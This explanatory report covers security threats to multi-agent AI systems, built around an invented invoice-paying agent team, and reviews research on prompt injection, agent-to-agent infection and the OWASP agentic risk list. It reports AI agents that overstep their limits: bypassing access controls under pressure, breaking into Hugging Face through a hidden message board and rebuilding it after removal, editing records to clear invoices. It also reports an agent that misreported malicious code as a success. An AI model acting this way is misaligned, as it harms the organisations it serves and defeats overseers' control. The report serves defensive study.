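# Security and Integrity of Multi-Agent AI Systems in Production

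## What is a multi-agent system, and what must stay intact for it to be secure?

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents whose outputs affect one another. Each agent consists of an AI model and software that lets the model work towards a goal by using tools and taking actions, such as reading a mailbox, running code or paying a bill. Companies split work among agents because the parts of a job need different skills and permissions. This creates a security problem because agents act on what other agents send them, so an attacker who reaches one agent may be able to influence another that the attacker cannot contact directly.

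### From one agent to a team

The US government officially describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. This description comes from the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

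The model only produces text. The scaffolding sends it a text containing the goal, a description of the available tools and a history of the work so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the mailbox for unread invoices. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffolding stops it. Because the scaffolding is ordinary software and handles every request before any action is taken, defenders can make it refuse a request. But anything the agent reads while working is added to the same text as its instructions.

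Developers connect agents in several ways. In the most familiar arrangement, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or a plain program, divides a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes a typical customer system in which an orchestrator checks whether an employee's question is in scope, then delegates it to specialist agents that query company data, run code and consult confidential documents. In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, each passing its output to the next. In a network of peers, any agent may contact any other, and no agent needs to have the whole plan.

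*SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent when its participants are separately addressable and can affect one another through messages, shared data, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models doesn't matter, so four agents running on one model qualify, while a single agent that drafts, criticises and revises its own work does not. The survey calls each participant a principal, a word that security engineers use more broadly for any person, agent or service they can identify and hold to permissions.

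Two open protocols standardise the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a common way to reach tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives independent agents a common way to hand one another tasks and follow their progress. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose manager agent reads the kitchen's inventory through MCP and negotiates with the suppliers' agents through A2A. Adopting a protocol does not make a system safe. MCP's maintainers write that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and leave consent and access control to the people who build on it.

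### The invoice team

Consider an invented company that pays its suppliers through four agents. It will serve as the example throughout.

The reader opens supplier emails and writes a short summary of each. The checker compares every invoice with the purchase order and with the supplier file, a shared record of each supplier's contact details and bank account. The payer can move money. The coordinator, or orchestrator, assigns the work, passes on the results and keeps the supplier file up to date. The payer's software releases a payment only if the coordinator has requested it, the checker has approved it and the account appears in the supplier file. A person must also sign for any payment above £20,000. A log stores every step.

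The design is fairly careful. It gives access to the money to an agent that never opens email, and leaves contact with strangers to another agent that lacks this access.

### What must stay intact

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means only parties with permission can read information, so one supplier cannot learn another's prices. Availability means the system works when people need it, even if someone floods the mailbox with junk invoices. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed the system's messages, stored data, authority or decisions. CAISI says that even a model no attacker has compromised can put all three at risk, since it may pursue the wrong objective by itself.

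For a team that moves money, integrity matters most, and it helps to divide it into five requirements.

- Messages: each message comes from the sender it names and arrives with its content and origin intact. If the reader reports £1,840, the checker must not receive £18,400. Nor may "the supplier asks us to change the account" turn into "change the account".
- Shared state: only legitimate changes reach the memory, plans, files and summaries that more than one agent can read or write. A false account number in the supplier file can misdirect payments for months after someone has deleted the email that put it there.
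- Authority: permission to act stays within the purpose and limits that its owner set. The company lets the payer settle genuine invoices. An outsider who gets a sentence into the coordinator's input should not gain the use of that permission.
- Group decisions: a joint decision rests on judgements that are sound and sufficiently independent. A payment needs both the coordinator and the checker, but if both rely on the same summary from the reader, their two approvals are worth little more than one.
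- Records: the log shows truthfully which agent did what, on whose instruction and on the basis of what source. Engineers call the last part provenance, a record of where a piece of data or an instruction came from and what it passed through.

Most of this list follows the points where Yang and colleagues trace attacks from one participant to another: message transfer, the spread of stored state, the transfer of authority, and collective commitment. Records fall under what they call detection and intervention, because defenders can act only on what they can observe.

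Message integrity requires more in a multi-agent system than in ordinary networking. Cryptography can show that a message arrived exactly as the reader agent sent it, but not that the agent's summary preserved the meaning of the email. Yang and colleagues warn that a run can be unsafe even when every exchange is valid, if a summary or handoff drops information about origin or purpose that a later decision needs.

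### Why a model can mistake data for orders

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that an agent will later read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages. The user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. An agent is hijacked when an attacker controls its output.

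SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it. It receives the company's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence, and no part of the model handles "data" differently from "instructions".

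Developers try to add the distinction afterwards by labelling each stretch of text as the system's, the user's or a tool's, and training the model to give some labels more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps these distinctions internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on that activity.

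They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. The model's private reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct labels and 83 percent with no labels. It still scored 85 percent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text had overridden its label. A message that sounds like it comes from a trusted source can therefore gain some of that source's authority. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2 percent where the classifier measured the least to 70 percent where it measured the most.

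Training has made models much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 percent succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. Later models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2 percent of the time when they had 15 attempts. Gray Swan's competition scenarios include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the invoice team's problem is one that testers try to cause.

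A low success rate is less reassuring the more attempts an attacker gets. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 140 emails, assuming the attempts are independent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a similar point about an email assistant that withstood some 6,000 attempts. He accepts that the labs' training is working but still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

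### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

David C recommends thinking of prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. The payer is such a deputy. It can log in to the company's bank account, so a criminal who can influence what it pays does not need to log in. Engineers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should use ordinary, predictable software to limit what a confused model can do.

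Two older principles serve that purpose, and CAISI lists both among the practices that organisations already borrow from conventional cybersecurity. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions that its task requires. Zero trust means that no request earns trust merely by coming from inside the organisation, so the system checks the sender's identity and permissions every time. (The credentials that make such checks possible are a subject of their own.)

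The invoice team applies least privilege by giving the reader no means of payment. David C endorses a stricter version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is clear and sensible for a single agent that reads strangers' emails, but it is hard to apply to a team. The supplier's information reaches the coordinator in the reader's summary, then the payer in the coordinator's request. If every agent that receives this information drops to the supplier's privileges, none may pay anyone, but if only the reader does, the supplier's words still reach agents that kept their privileges.

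### An attack in which every agent does its job

Suppose a criminal has read a supplier's stolen correspondence and knows that the company owes the supplier £18,400 for packaging. The criminal emails a convincing invoice in the supplier's name, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the company's accounts department has already confirmed the new account number. The criminal asks the company to update its record before paying. Fraudsters sent letters like this to human clerks long before AI, and a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will find nothing in this email.

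The reader agent summarises the invoice and anything else the supplier wants the company to know. It writes: "Invoice for £18,400, packaging. Supplier's bank account has changed; accounts department has confirmed the new number." The summary is almost word for word, but it omits that the claims about the bank account came from outside the company. Other agents therefore receive them as a fellow agent's report, and message integrity has failed even though nobody tampered with a message in transit.

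The coordinator's job includes keeping the supplier file current. It has a confirmed change from a member of its team, so it enters the new account number, which makes the shared state false.

The checker compares the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier file. The goods, amount and account number all match, so it approves. But the invoice and the supplier file both contain the criminal's account number, so the check doesn't give the company the second opinion it wanted.

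The payer receives a genuine request from the coordinator and a genuine approval from the checker, for an amount below the limit and an account in the file. Both senders would pass a zero-trust check because they are the agents they claim to be. The payer sends the money, using the company's authority for a purpose the company never approved. Yang and colleagues analyse laboratory attacks that follow the same pattern, which they call control-flow hijacking. Outside content passes through trusted agents to one with a powerful tool, and each step can look valid to the agent that takes it. The violation is clear only when someone traces origin and authority across the whole run.

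The log will not make that easy, because it shows a summary, an update, an approval and a payment, and lists the coordinator as the source of the new account number. When the real supplier sends an invoice next month with its own bank details, the checker will flag it as suspicious.

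## Who can attack such a system, and by what routes?

The invoice fraud succeeded although every agent did its job, so inspecting the agents one at a time might reveal nothing to fix. Yang and colleagues therefore analyse the whole run. They describe an attack by the attacker's starting position, the interfaces through which their influence passes, and the resulting security failure.

### Positions, interfaces and failures

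An attacker can start from one of four positions. An outsider controls only content or services outside the system, like the criminal who emailed the invoice. A user works through a company-authorised interface, like an employee who asks the coordinator about payments. A member controls one or more agents. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the monitoring, the store that holds the supplier file or the software that routes messages.

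Attackers in the same position can do different amounts of damage. One member may only be able to send messages, while another can also write to the supplier file. A usable threat model therefore states the attacker's position, what the attacker can change, how long the access lasts and which property the company wants to protect. An attacker's position can also improve. An outsider whose email hijacks the agent that reads it can then do much of what a member can.

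The attacker's influence then crosses one or more of six interfaces:

- Admission: users, new agents and outside data enter the system. The supplier's email comes in here, and so would a fifth agent.
- Message transfer: one agent sends information to another, as when the reader's summary goes to the coordinator.
- State propagation: one agent writes something that another reads later, such as an account number in the supplier file. The influence can outlast the conversation that produced it.
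- Authority transfer and action: an agent delegates a permission or uses one, as when the payer sends money.
- Collective commitment: several outputs become one decision, such as the coordinator's request plus the checker's approval.
- Detection and intervention: monitors, people and software watch the other five interfaces, and block or repair what goes wrong there.

Yang and colleagues distinguish seven families of failure, and the invoice fraud produced four of them. The false claim spread from the reader's conversation to the supplier file, where it continued to have an effect (a containment failure). The coordinator and the checker stopped providing separate evidence (loss of independence), so their joint approval was unsound (a failure of collective-decision integrity). The company's payment authority was then used for a purpose the company had never approved (a transitive authorisation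 failure).

The other three are breaches of confidentiality between agents, loss of availability when an attack on a shared component degrades service for the rest, and failure of goal integrity, when interaction steers the system away from its authorised objective.

Certain combinations of position, interface and failure recur across the literature. The survey groups them into eight paths.

| Path | Usual attacker | Main interfaces | Typical failure |
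|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition: acceptable inputs do harm when combined | Outsider or user | Admission, messages, decisions | Unsound decision, misused authority |
| Propagation and persistence: influence spreads or remains | Outsider or member | Admission, messages, state | Containment |
| Routing and role manipulation: the attacker changes who hears what, or who does what | Member or infrastructure | Admission, messages, decisions | Containment, unsound decision, misused authority |
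| Coordination and manipulation: members collude or sway the group | Member | Messages, decisions | Lost independence, unsound decision |
| Steering through peers or state: the group drifts to another goal | Member | Messages, state, decisions | Goal integrity |
| Leakage between agents | User, member or infrastructure | Messages, state, authority | Confidentiality |
| Delegation and authority: influence reaches a privileged agent | Outsider or member | Messages, state, authority | Misused authority |
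| Shared resources and controls: the attacker blocks or exhausts them | Member or infrastructure | Messages, authority, detection | Availability |

The evidence for these paths is uneven. Researchers have studied propagation and collective manipulation heavily. There is little direct evidence of steering, because a study must show that the agents stopped pursuing an authorised objective, not merely that they performed worse. The direct evidence for attacks on shared resources comes from a single attack, CORBA, in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent.

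### Three routes through the invoice team

The fraud followed the delegation path from admission through message transfer, shared state and a collective decision to the payer's authority. The money left at the last step, but the information that would have exposed the fraud was lost during message transfer, when the reader left it out of its summary. A check on the payer would have needed that information.

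A user can cause a leak by combining answers from different agents. Suppose a purchasing employee may ask about orders and payments but may not see what the packaging supplier charges per box. The employee asks the coordinator how many boxes were in the last order, and the checker, which reads purchase orders, answers 4,000. The next day the employee asks what the company paid for that order, and the payer answers £18,400. Dividing the payment by the number of boxes gives the price, £4.60 a box. Both agents followed their own disclosure rules, and a filter that searched each answer for a unit price would have found none.

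An attacker who controls the routing path does not need to fool any model. Suppose a supplier, whose account is legitimately in the supplier file, breaks into the software that carries messages between the agents. The supplier submits a correct invoice for £900 and an inflated one for £9,000. The checker approves the first and rejects the second, but the supplier swaps the invoice numbers on the two verdicts before they reach the coordinator and the payer. The coordinator then requests payment of £9,000, and the payer's software finds a request, an approval, a known account and an amount below the limit for a human signature. Better training against prompt injection would not prevent this attack, because every agent read its input correctly.

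### Testing whether a failure is truly multi-agent

An attack on a team of agents may succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with how the agents interact. If hidden text in an email makes the agent reading it misstate an amount, the same model might make the same mistake working alone. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play, and for three of them the test is to remove the relation between the agents and rerun the attack.

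Suppose a tester attacks the invoice team 100 times with the false change of bank account and succeeds 20 times. The tester then cuts the connection between the reader and the coordinator by giving the coordinator the original email instead of a summary, while keeping the model, tools and permissions the same.

If the attack still succeeds about 20 times, the failure is inherited, because the coordinator is easy to fool. If it succeeds 5 times, interaction amplified an existing weakness, perhaps because the coordinator is more likely to act on another agent's report than on an email from an unknown sender. Amplification can also make the damage spread further or last longer, or give the attack more privileges, so a tester who records only the success rate may miss it. If the attack never succeeds, the failure is composition-induced, meaning that it appears only when agents or steps combine.

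A composed attack on the invoice team might use two emails. A criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox asks the company to record a second account for refunds, and the coordinator does so. Two weeks later, the criminal sends an invoice payable to that account. The checker finds the account in the file and approves the invoice. Neither email would work alone, because the refund request moves no money and the invoice would fail the check if the account weren't on file. To show that the combination causes the harm, a tester has to send each email alone and then both together. Yang and colleagues note that Arif, Lou and Zheng ran controls of this kind on prompts split into fragments.

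Removing the relation doesn't work for what the survey calls structurally multi-agent failures, such as collusion or the manipulation of a quorum. Suppose the reader and the checker secretly coordinate to get bad invoices approved. If the tester removes one of them, the collusion rate falls to zero only because collusion requires at least two agents. The tester has to keep both agents and vary the relation between them, for example by comparing runs in which the checker relies on the reader's summary with runs in which it receives its own copy of the email.

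An attack that fails in all of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3 percent, so a tester can mistake a rare inherited weakness for a composed one. Cutting a connection may also change what the agents remember or who can observe them, and then the tester can't tell which change mattered. Interaction can also help, because a second agent may catch what the first one missed. Most of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack the comparison needed for the kind of failure each evaluation covers.

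To address an inherited failure, the company should improve the reader or limit it more tightly. But it could improve every agent separately and still lose the money to a composed failure.

### The OWASP list

Practitioners are more likely to know the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. OWASP released the edition "for 2026" on 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts with developing it (OWASP, 2025). It was still the edition on OWASP's site in late November 2026.

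| Entry | What goes wrong | Relations between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes an agent's goal | Incidental |
| 2. Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Incidental |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits or reuses authority it should not have | Central |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent loads a malicious or fake tool, prompt, model or outside agent | Partial |
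| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | Incidental |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later behaviour | Partial |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays agents' messages | Central |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows | Central |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harm because they trust an agent too much | Incidental |
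| 10. Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose, and may collude or copy itself | Central |

Four of the ten entries in OWASP's list are chiefly about what passes between agents, and these have the least evidence of incidents or exploits in its launch post. In that post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the risks "are not theoretical" and attach a named incident or exploit to six of the ten entries. Rogue Agents is the only one of the four with such an example, which involved a single coding agent that deleted a production database. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, offers a scenario in which a detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and defence agents, acting on that mistake, shut down parts of the company's own network.

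The list helps developers decide what to look at. They can go through its ten headings in an afternoon, find suggested mitigations under each, and discuss them with an auditor who uses the same names. But the headings mix causes with consequences. A reviewer could correctly file the invoice fraud under memory poisoning, privilege abuse and cascading failures without learning in which order they happened or where to stop the attack. The path analysis of Yang and colleagues is better for working that out, but it takes much longer. Its categories also come from research, so a path described in many papers is not necessarily common in practice. A sensible approach for a company is to use the Top 10 to choose its questions and then trace paths for the few actions, like payments, where a mistake would be serious. OWASP's longer *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) is meant for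 such work and applies OWASP's full catalogue of threats to systems with several agents.

### When nobody is attacking

Every attack path in the survey begins with an adversary, but a system can breach its own security without one. CAISI's Federal Register notice (2026) gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model meets the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases by sorting threats by source: flaws within the agent, outside adversaries, or the agent's interactions with tools, people and other agents.

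The same failures as in the fraud can occur without a criminal. Suppose the company tells the coordinator to clear all invoices by the end of the month, and the checker rejects one because its account number isn't in the supplier file. The coordinator, which has permission to edit the file, adds the number and resubmits the invoice, and the checker approves it. As in the fraud, the record is false, the second opinion is worthless, and the coordinator has misused its authority.

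Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports a similar result. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models' hacking abilities with AI labs, built a simulated corporate network in which a lead agent assigned research to an analyst agent. A user asked for information from a restricted document, and the analyst reported that it could not continue because of an access error. The lead's instructions never mentioned security, but they told it not to accept refusals and to have its sub-agents work around obstacles. Nobody had injected an instruction, yet the lead pressed the analyst with growing urgency until the analyst found a weakness in the document system, bypassed the access controls and returned the restricted information.

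Irregular attributes the escalation to a feedback loop between the agents. The loop clearly mattered, since the analyst had stopped before the lead pushed it. But in another of Irregular's scenarios, a single agent whose instructions stressed urgency disabled a server's defences in some runs. Under the four-way test, the two-agent case therefore looks more like amplification than composition. Running a single agent with the lead's instructions and the analyst's tools would test this.

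The same uncertainty surrounds a much larger case. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and that the agents rebuilt their network within two days. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing so, and that they used exploits other agents had shared. Yet Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have strengthened its members' existing tendency to cheat and given them the tools to act on it.

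### When agents can create agents

Many protections for group decisions assume a limit on how many participants are faulty. The classical limit comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how a group can agree when some members lie or behave arbitrarily. Its guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the participants be faulty.

A group of n agents with f faulty members can't wait for everyone to answer, because the faulty members may stay silent. It must therefore be able to decide after hearing from n − f agents. But the silent agents may be honest and slow, in which case all f faulty members are among those who answered. The n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Seven agents can tolerate two malicious ones, because the group decides after hearing from five, of which at least three are honest. If three of the seven are malicious,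 as in the example that Yang and colleagues use, the group may decide on four answers of which only one is honest.

This arithmetic assumes that n and f are fixed. If a malicious agent creates s children that follow its instructions, both numbers rise by s, and the guarantee fails once s reaches (n − 3f)/2. One malicious agent among seven needs two children to make three of nine agents malicious, which is exactly a third. One among 100 needs 49. The attacker doesn't have to compromise any of the honest agents. In ordinary networks, security engineers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

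An agent with a harmless design can start out compromised if its parent, the agent that created it, passes on memory containing an attacker's instructions. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models a system whose population of agents grows during a run. Each new agent has one parent and receives a role, a set of capabilities, a lifespan, and all, some or none of the parent's memory. The researchers demonstrated the inheritance attack in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They also demonstrated children that had access to resources beyond their role, children that worked from outdated copies of memory, and a child that could shut down its sibling. The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, so the weakness lay in the framework and not in one company's model.

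Malicious agents that can shut down sibling agents can also exceed the limit by reducing the number of honest ones. A system of seven agents can tolerate two malicious ones, but if those two terminate an honest agent, they become two among six and the guarantee no longer holds.

Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a claim to tolerate a given share of malicious agents is incomplete until the system's designers define who counts as a participant and what trust a new agent inherits. A simple rule would be to fix the set of voters before the run and give no vote to the agents they create. This would stop new agents from adding votes, though they could still influence the voters through messages and shared memory.

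Voters can also fail together, even when the membership is fixed. Anderson warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to go wrong too. If seven checkers run on the same model and read the same deceptive invoice, all seven may become faulty at once.

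## Does one hijacked agent corrupt the others?

It can, but the attack spreads only if another agent acts on what the hijacked agent sends and then passes the attack on. If a hijacked reader agent gets the coordinator to change a bank account, the company loses money, but the attack stops there unless the coordinator also sends the attacker's instructions to the checker and the payer. Researchers have made agents do both in laboratories since 2024, though several of the experiments below measure only whether an agent acts on what the hijacked agent sends.

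### The early experiments

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built pipelines in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined its output. They planted an instruction in the document for each agent to carry out the attacker's task and copy the instruction into its output. They compared this with an injection that reached the second agent but did not copy itself. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

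When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying attack succeeded 14 percent more often than the ordinary one on GPT-4o, and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack did about 20 percent worse, but the ordinary one rarely got past the second agent. The ordinary attack did slightly better at stealing data when more than three agents could see the full history, probably because copying gave each agent another task it could get wrong.

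Attacks succeeded more often overall against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better at ignoring the planted instruction. When GPT-4o did follow the instruction, it carried out the attack and copied it accurately, while GPT-3.5 often did nothing or made an error.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one hijacked citizen. The attack reached everyone in a town of 10 within five turns and everyone in a town of 50 in about 11, but only when it also manipulated the agents' memory system into ranking it as important. Each agent recalled just three memories at a time, and without this manipulation the number of hijacked agents soon fell to zero.

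In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) gave the orchestrator false information about the task. A user asked the system to open a web page or file that the attacker had disguised as an error report. The agent that opened it passed the fake error to the orchestrator, which responded by having another agent run the attacker's code. The researchers tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with two GPT-4o models and, where the framework supported them, two Gemini 1.5 models.

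The web version succeeded in 45 to 64 percent of trials on average, depending on the orchestrator, against at most 1 percent for ordinary prompt injections. GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked directly, but teams built on it ran the code in 58 to 90 percent of the web trials. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. Because the agents trusted each other's status reports, the attack could succeed without any of them adopting the attacker's goal.

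### Do the results hold for newer models?

A hijacked agent corrupts the others to some extent. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could spread an idea or a goal by persuasion. In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent an ideology and a drive to spread it, and used another model to refine that agent's instructions over many generations. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

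An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Converted Gemini agents often wrote files to preserve the ideology, but seriously harmful actions were rare.

The second experiment resembled a large, loose network. Two agents met, exchanged messages and lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. The researchers followed attacks through up to 10 such meetings. Attacks that asked for an action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source, kept spreading at a fairly constant rate because they told each agent to copy the text exactly. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy attack in the coding team, was about as susceptible here as the much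 smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the attack into Sonnet's configuration file, the model deleted the text and warned its partner. General ability is therefore a poor guide to a model's resistance, and a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found models much more susceptible in a different test. They had a Qwen model with weakened refusals begin a forbidden task, such as an improper software release, and stop just before the harmful step. They then gave the whole history to another model and told it only to continue. The four models in the main comparison caused harm in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 percent of inherited ones. They also caused harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often when they inherited the history than when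 they were directly asked to do the same thing.

Those figures come from 20 scenarios, each run once per model and condition, so a single scenario changes a result by five percentage points. The test was also harsher than one using an ordinary message from another agent, because the history appeared as the recipient's own earlier work. It covered only one handoff and didn't check whether the recipient would recruit other agents. Still, it identifies a weakness that the persuasion experiments could miss. Sonnet 4.6 refused a self-copying message because it recognised a worm, but an unfinished task contains no request to spread anything.

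The early finding that agents can infect one another still holds, but the early success rates are a poor guide to the risk in a team built on newer models, some of which stop the spread completely.

### A simple calculation

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new cases that one case causes. The same idea roughly describes how a hijacking spreads between agents. The figures here are illustrative.

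Suppose a hijacked agent messages 4 others, and each message has a 0.3 probability of hijacking its recipient. Each hijacked agent then hijacks an average of R = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 others, so the attack can grow. With 3 contacts, R is 0.9 and the attack tends to die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues express this threshold, R = 1, as 1/p contacts, where p is the probability of infection. In their chain of meetings, agents that stored the attack in the file that loads with their instructions passed it on in 55 percent of attempts, which gives a threshold of about two contacts. Agents that stored it in another file passed it on in 17 percent of attempts, mostly because they never mentioned it, which gives a threshold of about six.

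A hijack that dies out can still do harm. At R = 0.9, the first hijacked agent leads to 0.9 others on average, those lead to 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents including the first. Cutting contacts to 2 lowers R to 0.6 and the total to 2.5, so it is worthwhile even when R is already below 1.

An attack with R above 1 can still die out. Suppose each hijacked agent contacts four others and hijacks each with probability 0.3, so R = 1.2. Let x be the probability that an attack starting from one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the four contacts must either resist, with probability 0.7, or become hijacked and start a branch that itself dies out, with probability 0.3x. So x = (0.7 + 0.3x)⁴, which gives x ≈ 0.6. Because this attack dies out about 60 percent of the time, a few harmless test runs would be weak evidence of safety.

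Real systems break the assumptions behind this arithmetic in several ways:

- The supply of new agents is limited. The invoice team has only three agents besides the reader, so the attack soon runs out of targets, but by then it controls the payer.
- Attackers can try again. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a hijacked agent reframes its request after a refusal. Three independent attempts at 0.3 each would raise the probability to 0.66, and R with four contacts from 1.2 to 2.6.
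- A hijacking can last. The AgentWorm attack writes itself into a file that the agent loads at the start of every session, so the agent keeps making contacts until someone cleans the file. In the version of the formula that Wu and colleagues use, halving the time to recovery halves R.
- Nobody may know all the contacts. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), attacks spread through documents that people ask their assistants to read and write, although the assistants never message each other. Wu and colleagues also found that two supposedly separate containers, started with the default settings of a common coding-agent tool, could exchange data over a shared network.
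- The probability differs between agents, and agents on the same model may fail together. An average of 0.3 could describe a team in which every agent is somewhat resistant, or one in which a few always give in.
- The attack can change on the way. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw agents retell an ideology in milder words until little of it was left, though the urge to pass something on survived.

### Communication structure

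Limiting contact usually slows the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two layouts of the coding team. In the first, the initial agent could message everyone, while in the second it could reach the rest only through one other agent. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the second layout, although the researchers had refined the attacks for the first. *Prompt Infection* found a similar effect when agents saw less of the message history. False claims can also spread between agents without an attacker's instructions. For these, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates R at 0.86 in a ring, where each agent talks to its neighbours, and 1.21 in a network where a few hubs have most of the connections.

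In a small team, the way agents are connected may hardly affect how far an error spreads, because every agent is within a few steps of the others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in one agent in each of six frameworks, which arranged three or four agents as a chain, a star (where everything goes through a central agent) or a mesh (where agents talk to each other directly). The error's final cascade rate was 100 percent in five frameworks and 89 percent in the sixth.

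Structure also determines how much of a task each agent can see, which can matter more than the number of connections. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests on a single agent and on teams with one orchestrator or planner and four specialists. The attacker was a malicious user, not a hijacked agent, so the results concern how well a team recognises harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

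| Environment | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

In the browser, the star was the worst arrangement. Its orchestrator split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps such as "click here", and no specialist saw the overall goal. Agents in the mesh saw the whole goal and refused more often than a single agent did. For code, the chain was worst, perhaps because each agent received the harmful request as a normal specification from the agent before it. The desktop tests used only 44 tasks, so the gap between the single agent and the chain is two tasks versus seven.

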